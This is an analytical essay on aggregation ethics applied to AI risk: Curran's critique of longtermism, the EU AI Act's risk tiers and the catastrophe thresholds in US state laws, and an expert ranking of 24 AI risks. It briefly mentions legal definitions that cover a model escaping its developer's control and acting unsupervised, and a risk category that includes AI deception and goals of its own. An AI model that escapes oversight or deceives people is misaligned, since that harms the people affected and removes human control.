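Emma Curran thinks that people who doubt aggregation should refuse such trades. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all. Funding the research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average.

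On the ladder, the research is worth 0.5 to each of the 100 million people. A full aggregator funds it, because its total value is 50,000,000, against about 10,000,000 for treating the patients. On the ex ante view, a limited aggregator treats the patients, because 0.5 is far below one hundredth of the 1,000,000 at stake for each of them. An opponent of aggregation also treats the patients.

Curran supports the limited aggregator's verdict with a version of Voorhoeve's sympathy test. In it, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, and nobody else can help. Most people think he must cross, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If he is not permitted to put avoiding that risk ahead of the child's life, his claim against the risk is irrelevant to hers, and so are the claims of the 100 million.

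The example is convincing about Harry, but he is only one person. Suppose he could save ten children by pressing a button that also created a one-in-two-million chance of killing everybody in a country of 100 million. Many people would hesitate, perhaps partly because creating a danger is different from failing to prevent one, but surely also because of the number of people at risk.

### Why it matters that the risks strike together

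Curran argues that the ex post view doesn't rescue the research, even though it favoured the many unnamed users of AI search. One way of applying the view shows why. In "Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk" (2021), Steuwer describes a method, which according to Francis he doesn't endorse, of identifying people by how they fare under a policy, starting with the person who loses most, then the person who loses second most, and so on.

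If each of the 100 million ran a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, about 100 would die. The person who loses most would almost certainly die, so her claim would be nearly 1,000,000. But if the catastrophe kills everyone or no one, even the person who loses most has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Halving that chance gives her a claim of 0.5, the same as on the ex ante view.

Curran thinks this difference matters morally. If the risks were separate, Arthur could tell the ten patients that he was letting them die because about fifty other people would otherwise have died. When the risk is shared, he can't say that, since he is almost certain that nobody else would have died. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, an earlier version of the argument, Curran (2022) therefore rejects what Steuwer calls "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss", and holds that two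 policies can save the same number of lives on average and still call for different choices.

Francis has to reject this, because on his view a woman's claim can't depend on whether her neighbours would die at the same time as her. He also objects to identifying people by how they fare. Nobody in the country can say from her own point of view that she is the person who will lose most. He thinks that when everyone has the same information, each person's claim should match the risk she believes she faces.

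### People alive now

Curran's main target is *longtermism*, the view that we should focus on the very far future because so many people may live then. The 100 million people in Arthur's case are alive today, but the argument can apply to living people too. It grants future people the same kind of claims as everyone else, so it doesn't depend on the non-identity problem. Future people's claims are weak because we can change their chances so little, and that is often true of living people. Curran accepts that the argument very plausibly covers many present-day efforts to reduce the risk of natural disasters.

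It therefore also covers weapons filters. On the ladder, a filter has to cut a person's own chance of death by at least one in 100 before her claim counts against somebody's certain death. Some experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe higher than that, but the strength of a claim depends on how much the filter reduces the risk. If the risk is one in ten and the filter removes a thousandth of it, each person's chance of death falls by only one in 10,000, which is a claim of 100 on the ladder. Curran gives the same answer to critics who say that the dangers longtermists worry about are large. But she allows that people who will be very badly off might deserve extra weight, which could strengthen their claims.

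In another objection, Kacper Kowalczyk suggests that we could decide which claims are relevant before we discount them for probability. The 100 million would then have claims against death, which are plainly relevant to the patients' claims and would outweigh them in total even after discounting. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that makes many journeys much shorter but creates a tiny risk that a falling plane will kill the only inhabitant of a remote island. If the islander's claim counts as a full claim against death when we judge relevance, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant and the airline may not use the route, which is far too strict.

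Her reply works against Kowalczyk's suggestion but not against Francis. On Francis's view, the islander's claim stays relevant but is too weak to exclude the passengers' claims from consideration, so the airline may use the route. The claims of the 100 million also stay relevant, and Arthur funds the research. Curran can still say that this disrespects the ten patients. The dispute is then about whether Arthur owes them a justification based on what he expects to happen or only one based on the risks other people face.

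Michael Otsuka has suggested that opponents of aggregation could also defend a government policy of saving the greater number on average, because the policy would be in everyone's interest beforehand. Suppose nobody in Arthur's country yet knows who will need the treatment. Each person has a one-in-ten-million chance of being one of the ten patients, while the research cuts her chance of death by five in ten million, so she should prefer the research. This is a good argument for setting a budget in advance, but it is harder to make to the ten patients once they are ill.

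Curran doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. She notes that one could just as well reject limited aggregation, since it seems to ignore disasters that a sensible theory would at least let us try to prevent. She suspects that no theory can consistently let us try to prevent such disasters and also forbid us to let one man die to save any number of people from a delay.

### Certain deaths now or a possible catastrophe

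The table shows the verdicts in four choices. Because each danger kills everyone or no one, the ex ante and ex post versions of limited aggregation agree, provided we discount claims before judging their relevance.

| Choice | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation | Francis | No aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a one-in-100 risk to 10,000 people, or avoid 200 million refusals | Avoid the refusals | Remove the risk | Remove the risk | Remove the risk |
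| Remove a one-in-10,000 risk to a million people, or avoid 200 million refusals | Avoid the refusals | Avoid the refusals | Avoid the refusals | Remove the risk |
| Save 100 Texans, or remove a one-in-10,000 risk to eight million New Yorkers | Protect the New Yorkers | Save the Texans | Protect the New Yorkers | Save the Texans |
| Treat ten patients, or fund AI security research | Fund the research | Treat the patients | Fund the research | Treat the patients |

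Full aggregation and Francis's view favour preventing a catastrophe over preventing certain deaths now whenever that saves more lives on average. The usual forms of limited aggregation favour saving the people who would certainly die, unless the precaution makes a large difference to each person's chances. Opponents of aggregation also give priority to preventing certain deaths, but they defend filters more strongly than the other views do when refusals are the only harm.

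The limited aggregator's choices depend on where he sets the relevance threshold. If a claim counts when it is at least one ten-thousandth as strong as its strongest competitor, the New Yorkers' claims count and outweigh the Texans'. But refusals then also count against a one-in-100 risk of death, and 200 million of them outweigh the claims of the 10,000 people in the first row. If the threshold is one fiftieth, refusals no longer count against a one-in-10,000 risk, so he keeps the filter in the second row and still saves the Texans. He puts Arthur's patients first at any of these thresholds, because a claim of 0.5 is only one two-millionth as strong as a claim against certain death.

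## Legal thresholds: the EU's risk tiers and American catastrophe laws

Philosophers can leave the relevance threshold open, but legislators have to decide in advance which harms justify costly duties. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI into risk tiers and demands more of the companies behind riskier uses. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only the developers of the most powerful models, and define a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property loss or damage. Some of the wording in these laws works much like a relevance threshold, though nobody drafted them to fit a theory of aggregation.

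### The European tiers

The Act's strictest rules ban certain practices. For instance, nobody may use AI to score people's social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting because of the score. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*High-risk* systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and let people oversee the system. This tier covers safety-critical AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and border control.

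A lighter tier requires transparency. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, label deepfakes, and mark AI-made images, sound and text so that software can detect them. For most other systems, such as spam filters, companies have only a general duty to help staff understand the AI they work with.

Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, on which other companies build products. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regulators presume that it poses *systemic risk*, meaning it could do large-scale damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must then test the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

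In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The regulation adds two bans and postpones the high-risk duties, which were due to start that August, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Tier | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Harmful manipulation, social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans | AI-made intimate images without consent, child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
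| High-risk: listed uses | Screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products | AI in a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on sale) |
| Models with systemic risk | The leading general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

The delay has a lasting effect because a company that puts a hiring tool on the EU market before December 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't change the tool's design. The Commission had also not yet finalised its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

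### "Significant harm" to whom?

Only two of the ten bans in Article 5 require that the AI cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. One covers AI that manipulates or deceives people, and the other covers AI that exploits their age, disability or social situation. The wording of the two bans differs slightly in the Future of Life Institute's *Prohibited AI Practices*.

The manipulation ban applies if the system is likely to cause "that person, another person or group of persons significant harm". Suppose a company's AI sales assistant tricks 10 million people into spending €5 each. If a group suffers significant harm whenever its members' losses add up to a large sum, €50 million is surely enough, and the ban uses full aggregation. If individual members must lose something significant, the company hasn't broken this ban, however many people it tricks. A limited aggregator would expect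 that result when the competing claims are serious.

The wording allows both readings. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, authorities should consider how severe, lasting and widespread a harm is, but this doesn't settle which reading is right. European consumer law already forbids misleading sales tactics whether or not anyone lost much, so the company would be breaking the law on either reading.

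The ban on exploiting vulnerable people refers to harm to "that person or another person" but not to groups. Read literally, it would not stop a system that took €5 from each of 10 million people with dementia. But one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts without binding them, does mention groups in this context and includes harms that "may be accumulated over time".

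That phrase addresses an objection that Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised in "Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act" (2021), that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to pass a legal threshold. A system that tricks a pensioner out of €5 a day for ten years costs her about €18,000, though no single day's loss looks significant. Even an opponent of aggregation can add up losses within one life, as with an applicant's many rejections. The recital therefore fits limited aggregation, unless "accumulated" also means accumulated across the members of a group.

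The other bans don't require significant harm. Social scoring is illegal if it leads to treatment out of proportion to what a person did, even if the person loses only a library card. With these bans, the legislators seem to have considered wrongs as well as harms.

### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The Commission's original proposal for amending the Act did not ban sexual deepfakes. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They negotiated after the Grok episode. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Michael McNamara, one of the members responsible for the amendment, objected in the debate before Parliament's vote that companies were humiliating women and children "at scale".

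The scale may have motivated the ban, but one victim is enough for it to apply. From 2 December 2026, nobody may sell a system intended to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. Companies also may not sell a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images unless they have taken reasonable and adequate precautions. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had proposed a similar limit, covering only systems whose makers neither build in adequate safeguards nor correct misuse.

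The ban leaves out partly nude images that show no intimate parts, probably including many of the Grok images of women in bikinis. This looks like a relevance threshold, since these milder images stay outside the ban no matter how many people they depict. But the line depends on what an image shows rather than on what the victim loses, which is what a claim depends on. For example, the ban covers an explicit image that only its maker ever sees, but not a fake bikini photo that gets a teacher fired.

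Someone who uses such a tool at home may also escape the ban, because the Act's definition of a *deployer*, the person or body using an AI system, excludes personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law matters more for that kind of user. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make publishing sexual deepfakes a crime, but only where publication is likely to seriously harm the person depicted. The AI ban has no such threshold for harm to the individual.

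### When does a risk become significant?

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list of sensitive uses is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Systems that build profiles of individuals never qualify for this exemption. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but must write down its reasons and register the system.

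Suppose an AI tool only sorts disability claims by postcode. It loses one file in 10,000, and each lost file costs the claimant months of income. If the tool handles five million claims a year, it seriously harms 500 people a year.

Whether that risk is significant depends on whose probability of harm is used. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but doesn't specify whose probability that is. On the ex ante view, each claimant has a one in 10,000 chance of a loss of 10,000, which gives a claim of 1, no stronger than a claim to avoid a nuisance. On the ex post view, the tool is practically certain to do serious harm to hundreds of people every year. A provider who wants the exemption will naturally describe the risk to each claimant separately.

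An official checking the provider's reasons should ask for both figures. The number of people matters here even to a limited aggregator, because the harm to each of the 500 is serious once it happens.

### Reporting one death or many small infringements

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents. A single death or serious harm to one person's health qualifies, so this part of the definition sets a threshold for severity but not for the number of people harmed. The definition also covers serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

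The clause on rights sets no minimum severity, so a scanner that illegally discriminates at an office door could belong in the same category as a fatal accident. The reporting deadlines even give some priority to the number of people affected. A provider has up to ten days to report a death but only two to report a *widespread infringement*, which harms the collective interests of people in several countries.

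A limited aggregator might find that order perverse if the infringement harms each person very little. But the deadlines don't force a regulator to choose between the reports, and speed helps more when a fault is still spreading than when the victim has already died. The priority would be harder to defend if the regulator had to drop a death investigation to meet the shorter deadline.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. These could include a chatbot user's suicide, even though ordinary chatbots aren't on the high-risk list, because the definition covers incidents that indirectly lead to a death.

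### How far the tiers resemble limited aggregation

If a spam filter wasted an hour a year for each of 400 million people, they would lose more than 45,000 years in total, yet the company would have no high-risk duties. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants for a firm with thirty employees would have all of them. A full aggregator would find this difficult to justify, while a limited aggregator would say that losing an hour isn't the kind of harm that should trigger heavy regulation.

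The resemblance weakens when only small things are at stake. On the relevance view, a minor claim is irrelevant only when it competes with a much stronger one. If fixing the filter would cost each customer and shareholder a few euros, a limited aggregator would add up the minor claims on both sides and probably favour fixing it. The Act's tiers don't depend on which claims compete, so it imposes no such duty even when no serious claim is at stake. A defender could reply that inspectors' time is scarce, so every new duty takes attention away from somebody's serious claim. That is a good argument against inspecting spam filters, but a weaker one against a cheap rule that most companies would follow without inspections.

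The tiers also classify uses of AI rather than the claims of individual people. The same hiring tool may do no harm to a financially secure applicant and leave another out of work for years, but its provider has the same duties towards both. An ordinary chatbot falls in the transparency tier even though some of its users' lives may be in danger.

Some of the Act's rules also take into account how many people are affected. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must look at the intensity of the possible harm and how many people it could affect. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk partly because of its reach, and it presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 businesses in the EU use it. These rules don't amount to full aggregation, since numbers can reasonably affect how much attention a serious risk deserves.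 But a limited aggregator would check whether each person's loss is big enough to count before counting the people, and the rules don't require that.

### The same numbers in three American states

The American laws focus on catastrophes and leave other harms to other laws. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text that California enacted in September 2025. An amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. The table's reporting deadline and penalties for Illinois come from a late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

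| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| People dead or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property lost or damaged | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

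All three laws cover *frontier* models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical incidents. The Illinois bill also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

A harm counts towards a catastrophe only if it arises from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision. Those crimes are acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them.

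#### Fifty-one casualties

The casualty test comes close to limited aggregation. It counts only people who die or suffer a serious injury, so wasted afternoons and headaches don't count toward it, however many people have them. Deaths and serious injuries are usually grave or serious claims on the four-step ladder. But the laws don't define "serious injury", so a bad fracture that heals in a few months might count too, and that is probably only a moderate harm.

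The number 50 has no such basis. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* notes that New York's law also originally used 100. Under the final text, a chemical attack that kills 50 people and hurts nobody else falls short, while one that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody qualifies. Full aggregators, limited aggregators and opponents of aggregation would all put the 50 deaths first. On the ladder, the deaths total 50,000,000 and the injuries 510,000.

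A legislator can answer that any definition needs a cutoff and that this one isn't meant to rank disasters. In some cases the laws also set no minimum number of victims, and the cause of an injury matters more than how many people are hurt. For example, a developer must report losing control of a frontier model if this causes bodily injury to even one person.

The requirement of a single incident is more questionable. Suppose that 60 users of one chatbot kill themselves over a year, each after a separate conversation. Their claims are as strong as those of 60 people killed in one attack. Curran gives separate risks more weight than a shared risk with the same expected number of deaths, while the American laws do the reverse. A possible defence is that ordinary courts can deal with separate deaths one by one, whereas a single attack may overwhelm hospitals and leave nobody able to pay compensation.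 That would explain the difference without implying that the 60 users matter less.

#### A billion dollars, from whom?

The property test doesn't depend on how much each person loses, so it treats the two thefts below alike. Suppose a frontier model, acting without supervision, steals $51 from each of 20 million bank customers, a total of $1.02 billion. Each customer has a minor claim, and together the claims add up to 20,000,000 on the ladder. A full aggregator would weigh them the same as 20 deaths, while a limited aggregator would give them no weight against even one death. Now suppose the model instead steals $300,000 in savings from each of 3,400 people, again a total of $1.02 billion. These are serious claims worth 34,000,000, and for a limited aggregator they outweigh 33 deaths.

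All three laws exclude a fall in the value of shares, so a stock market crash can't meet the test on its own. California and New York define "property" to include intangible property, which probably covers a bank balance. But the early draft of SB 53 referred to "rights in money or property" and the final text refers only to property, so a company's lawyers could argue that purely financial losses don't count. Lost wages, wasted time and distress don't seem to count, since none of them is property. A blackout that cost 50 million people a day's pay might not qualify as a catastrophe unless it also damaged enough machines and buildings.

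An event can also meet the test when no individual loses much. If an AI-run cyberattack destroyed power equipment worth $1.1 billion, people might bear the loss mainly through slightly higher bills. Nothing in the laws implies that the two tests describe equally bad events, so the laws don't support dividing $1 billion by 50 to get a price of $20 million per casualty. Expert severity scales also lend themselves to this kind of calculation.

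The table compares five invented events. The European column assumes that the first four involve a model with systemic risk.

| Event | American catastrophe | European serious incident | Claims that count against a death, on limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a chemical weapon that kills 50 people and hurts no one else | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised cyberattack that seriously injures 51 people | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each injury is a serious harm |
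| An unsupervised theft of $51 from each of 20 million people | Yes, if the money counts as property | Probably | No |
| 60 suicides after separate conversations with a chatbot | No | Yes, if it contributed to them | Yes |
| A spam filter that wastes an hour for each of 400 million people | No | No | No |

### Objections from legal scholars

Lilian Edwards argued in "Regulating AI in Europe" (2022) that the draft AI Act's list of high-risk uses looked arbitrary and that the draft gave people affected by AI no rights of their own. Legislators acted on the second criticism. The final Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, and it gives people a right to an explanation when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. Legislators kept the list, which lets a company tell before it builds a system whether the high-risk duties will apply. They can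 also extend the Act's bans fairly quickly, as they did within months of the Grok episode.

In "Taking AI Risks Seriously" (2023), Claudio Novelli and colleagues object that the tiers depend too heavily on broad fields of use. They propose assessing particular scenarios with the factors climate scientists use to estimate risk, such as how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are. Considering the people affected would bring the law closer to a theory of claims, but regulators would need much more information and companies would have more chances to dispute the result. The postcode tool shows how much can depend on how a provider describes one small risk.

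Martin Ebers argues in "Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) that the Act doesn't properly weigh risks against benefits. Full aggregators should agree, since a system that helps millions of people a little may do more good than harm. A limited aggregator would count only some of the benefits, and would weigh earlier cancer diagnoses against a wrongful eviction but not slightly faster loan decisions. Ebers's objection is therefore strongest for medical AI, where a rule that delays a product can lead to deaths, as can one that lets a bad product through.

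Sandra Wachter objects in "Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives" (2024) that the law relies too much on companies to assess themselves. The usual reply is that regulators don't have the staff to check every system before it goes on sale. Registration lets outsiders see which companies claim the Article 6(3) exemption, but the 2026 amendment reduced the information those companies have to supply.

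### Who is left without a remedy

Margot Kaminski, in "Regulating the Risks of AI" (2023), warns that laws of this type manage risk across a population and tend to neglect compensation for the people who get hurt. The AI Act fits that description, since it lets people file complaints but not claim damages directly. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, cover software that kills or injures someone or damages property, but not software that wrongly denies a loan or a job. Victims of sexual deepfakes can still rely on national privacy or image rights, which the 2026 amendment expressly preserves.

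Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, even though the Act lists recovering welfare payments as a sensitive use. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and Robodebt's income averaging applied a formula that officials had chosen. Robodebt's victims would have had to rely on ordinary administrative law, as they did in Australia.

Consumer organisations in the EU can sue on behalf of many people when a company breaks the Act, so small losses can be added together in court. But they can't sue this way over most minor harms, because no rule covers them.

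The American laws mainly penalize failures such as hiding an incident, misleading the public or ignoring one's own safety plan, and only the state attorney general can sue for those penalties. California also lets safety staff sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers, but it gives the victims of a catastrophe no similar right. A developer that followed its plan and still caused 51 deaths would owe no penalty under any of the three laws. The families could sue under ordinary liability law, which these laws leave in place, as families of chatbot users already have. The 20 million customers who each lost $51 would be worse placed, because few would sue over so little except through a class action. Their combined losses would make the theft a catastrophe in law, but that wouldn't entitle any of them to a refund.

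## An expert ranking of 24 AI risks

In the American laws, a catastrophe starts at 51 casualties or just over a billion dollars of damage. Saeri and colleagues, whose severity scale measures events instead of individual losses, use a much higher threshold: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. They asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the experts gave 18 of them a chance of at least 10%. It would be a mistake to use the ranking to decide whether present harms or future disasters deserve more attention, mainly because a catastrophe on this scale can consist entirely of small losses.

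### How the experts rated the risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts came from 37 countries and had at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 163 people were eligible to rate AI's lack of transparency but only 34 were eligible to rate environmental harm.

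For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Giving 50 points to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic, for example, produces a mean severity of 3.7 out of 5. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

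| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

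"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether through misuse, a malfunction or an AI system with goals of its own. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations. No risk fell below 5%.

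These chances shouldn't be added together, because the categories overlap and one disaster could belong to several of them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. The press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining them. Other reports were less careful. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) summarised the result as a 20% chance that AI does something "catastrophic" or kills a million people, without mentioning money. Its headline also wrongly presented an average probability as a share of scientists, saying one in five think AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

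Saeri and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain their numbers are. Their experts know about AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Of 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although those are for a disaster that kills 800 million people. The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

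### A hundred thousand dollars per death

If a million deaths and $100 billion mark the same level, each death is worth $100,000. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,300 deaths.

Hurricane Harvey did about $125 billion of damage in 2017 and killed roughly a hundred people. This scale rates it a catastrophe, the same as an event that kills more than a million people. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says in the press release that nuclear engineers or airlines would find a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable. He is surely right about a million deaths, but Americans live with a much higher chance than 10% of a $100 billion hurricane in any five-year period.

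The dollar value of a casualty also changes from one level to the next. At the top of the "substantial" level it is about $1 million. "Severe" harm goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion, so a death there is worth $10,000. In a pilot test with six experts, catastrophic losses began where severe ones ended, at $10 billion. The researchers raised that threshold to $100 billion after the testers objected that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A loss of $50 billion now falls between the two levels.

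Saeri and colleagues do not claim that a death is worth $100,000, and they doubt that the levels match across kinds of harm. Some imprecision is reasonable in a survey that covers 24 risks. But ranking different harms requires some exchange rate between them, and anyone who compares the scores accepts the one implied by the levels.

Like the billion-dollar test in the American laws, the total doesn't show how many people share the loss. The next table divides $100 billion in three different ways and uses the four-step ladder to convert the losses into deaths.

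| Who loses $100 billion | Loss per person | Step on the ladder | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation (threshold 1/100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people | $100 | Minor | As bad as 1,000 deaths | Doesn't count against a death |
| 20 million people | $5,000 | Moderate | As bad as 2,000 deaths | Doesn't count against a death |
| 333,000 people | $300,000 | Serious | As bad as 3,300 deaths | As bad as 3,300 deaths |

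Even a full aggregator should therefore reject the scale, since on the ladder a million deaths are a thousand times as bad as a billion losses of $100. If the billion people were the poorest in the world, for whom $100 can be a month's income, their claims might be moderate, and the total would be as bad as 100,000 deaths, which is still only a tenth as bad as a million deaths.

### How much of a score could rest on small losses?

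False information and dangerous capabilities have nearly the same mean severity, at 3.44 and 3.49. Yet the experts thought dangerous capabilities much more likely to cause a catastrophe (21.5% versus 12.8%). The means are close because the experts expected more damage from false information at the lower severity levels. Without the catastrophic share, false information averages about 3.2 and dangerous capabilities about 3.1.

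Every risk scores at least 1, so only the points above 1 are informative. The catastrophic level contributes about a third of those points for dangerous capabilities and about a fifth for false information. The rest come from levels that small losses can easily reach when added together. For example, a scam that takes $20 from each of 100,000 people costs them $2 million in total, which counts as "substantial", the same level as a few dozen deaths.

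Small losses can also add up to the top level, because a risk had to reach that level in only one of the scale's ten areas of harm. In principle, the whole 12.8% for false information could come from people losing modest sums. Much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could too, since one expert wrote that cyberattacks already do more economic damage in a year than the catastrophic level requires.

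Some experts did reason this way in their written comments. One counted scams under false information, put Australian losses alone at around $10 billion a year, and doubted that anyone could keep the global cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. The Australian figure looks too high, since Australians reported about A$2 billion in scam losses for 2024, though many victims never report. Another expert, who thought the question was badly flawed, pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lose a year's work, the result is "catastrophic" even in a future where most people do well.

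Other experts had deaths in mind when they scored dangerous capabilities. One estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 extra casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and comments on the same risk also mention biological weapons. Small losses therefore probably explain more of the score for false information than of the score for dangerous capabilities. We can't tell how much more from the comments, because Saeri and colleagues published only three to five excerpts per risk and chose them partly to avoid repetition.

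The public data don't settle it either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* shows how the experts' points for each risk fell across the five levels in both scenarios. But each expert gave one set of points for a whole risk, not one for each area of harm, so nobody can separate deaths from financial losses. The points also don't show how many people would share a loss.

The ratings don't even show what the experts were comparing AI with. One expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Saeri and colleagues left this open. An expert who counts every scam that involves AI will give a much higher rating than one who counts only scams that wouldn't have worked without it.

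### Four programmes, ranked again

The data can't support a new ranking of all 24 risks, but four invented programmes show how the order depends on one's view of aggregation. A government can afford only one of them:

- The catastrophe programme cuts the chance of an event that would kill a million people, chosen at random from the whole world, by ten percentage points. That is about how much the experts thought pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.
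- The patient programme corrects a medical tool that will otherwise cause the deaths of 300 patients, whose names the hospital knows.
- The savings programme stops scammers from taking $300,000 each, their entire savings, from 20,000 people whom the police have already identified.
- The small-loss programme spares a billion people a certain loss of $100 each.

The catastrophe programme saves 100,000 lives on average. Spread across about eight billion people, that lowers each person's risk of death by one in 80,000, so each person has a claim of 12.5 on the ex ante view. Each patient has a claim of 1,000,000, each scam victim has a claim of 10,000, and each person facing a $100 loss has a claim of 1.

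| Programme | By mean severity on the expert scale | Full aggregation | Relevance view, ex ante claims | Relevance view, ex post relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Fourth | First | Third | First |
| Patients | Tied for second | Third | First | Second |
| Savings | Tied for second | Fourth | Second | Third |
| Small losses | First | Second | Fourth | Fourth |

The expert-scale column gives the oddest results. Preventing a certain loss of $100 billion lowers the mean severity by four points, from 5 to 1. The harms to the patients and the savings both count as "severe", so each of those programmes gains three points. Cutting the chance of a million deaths by ten percentage points gains only 0.4. The experts never faced this choice, and Saeri and colleagues don't recommend spending money this way. The column only shows what happens when we average severity scores as if the step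 from severe to catastrophic were no bigger than the step from negligible to minor.

Full aggregation ranks the catastrophe programme first, with claims totalling 100 billion, and the small losses second, with 1 billion. Under the relevance view with ex ante claims, neither counts against a certain death or the certain loss of someone's savings, so the patients come first and the scam victims second.

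The last column follows Francis's compromise between the ex ante and ex post views, so the claims against a small risk of death now count in the comparison with the patients' claims and outweigh them. The small losses still rank last.

A stricter ex post view, which sorts people by how they fare instead of by name, gives the same order here. Curran argued that this view wouldn't help in her example of ten patients, but the catastrophe in that example had a one-in-a-million chance. If the chance of catastrophe falls by ten percentage points, the people who fare worst each have a claim of 100,000, which is strong enough to count against a death.

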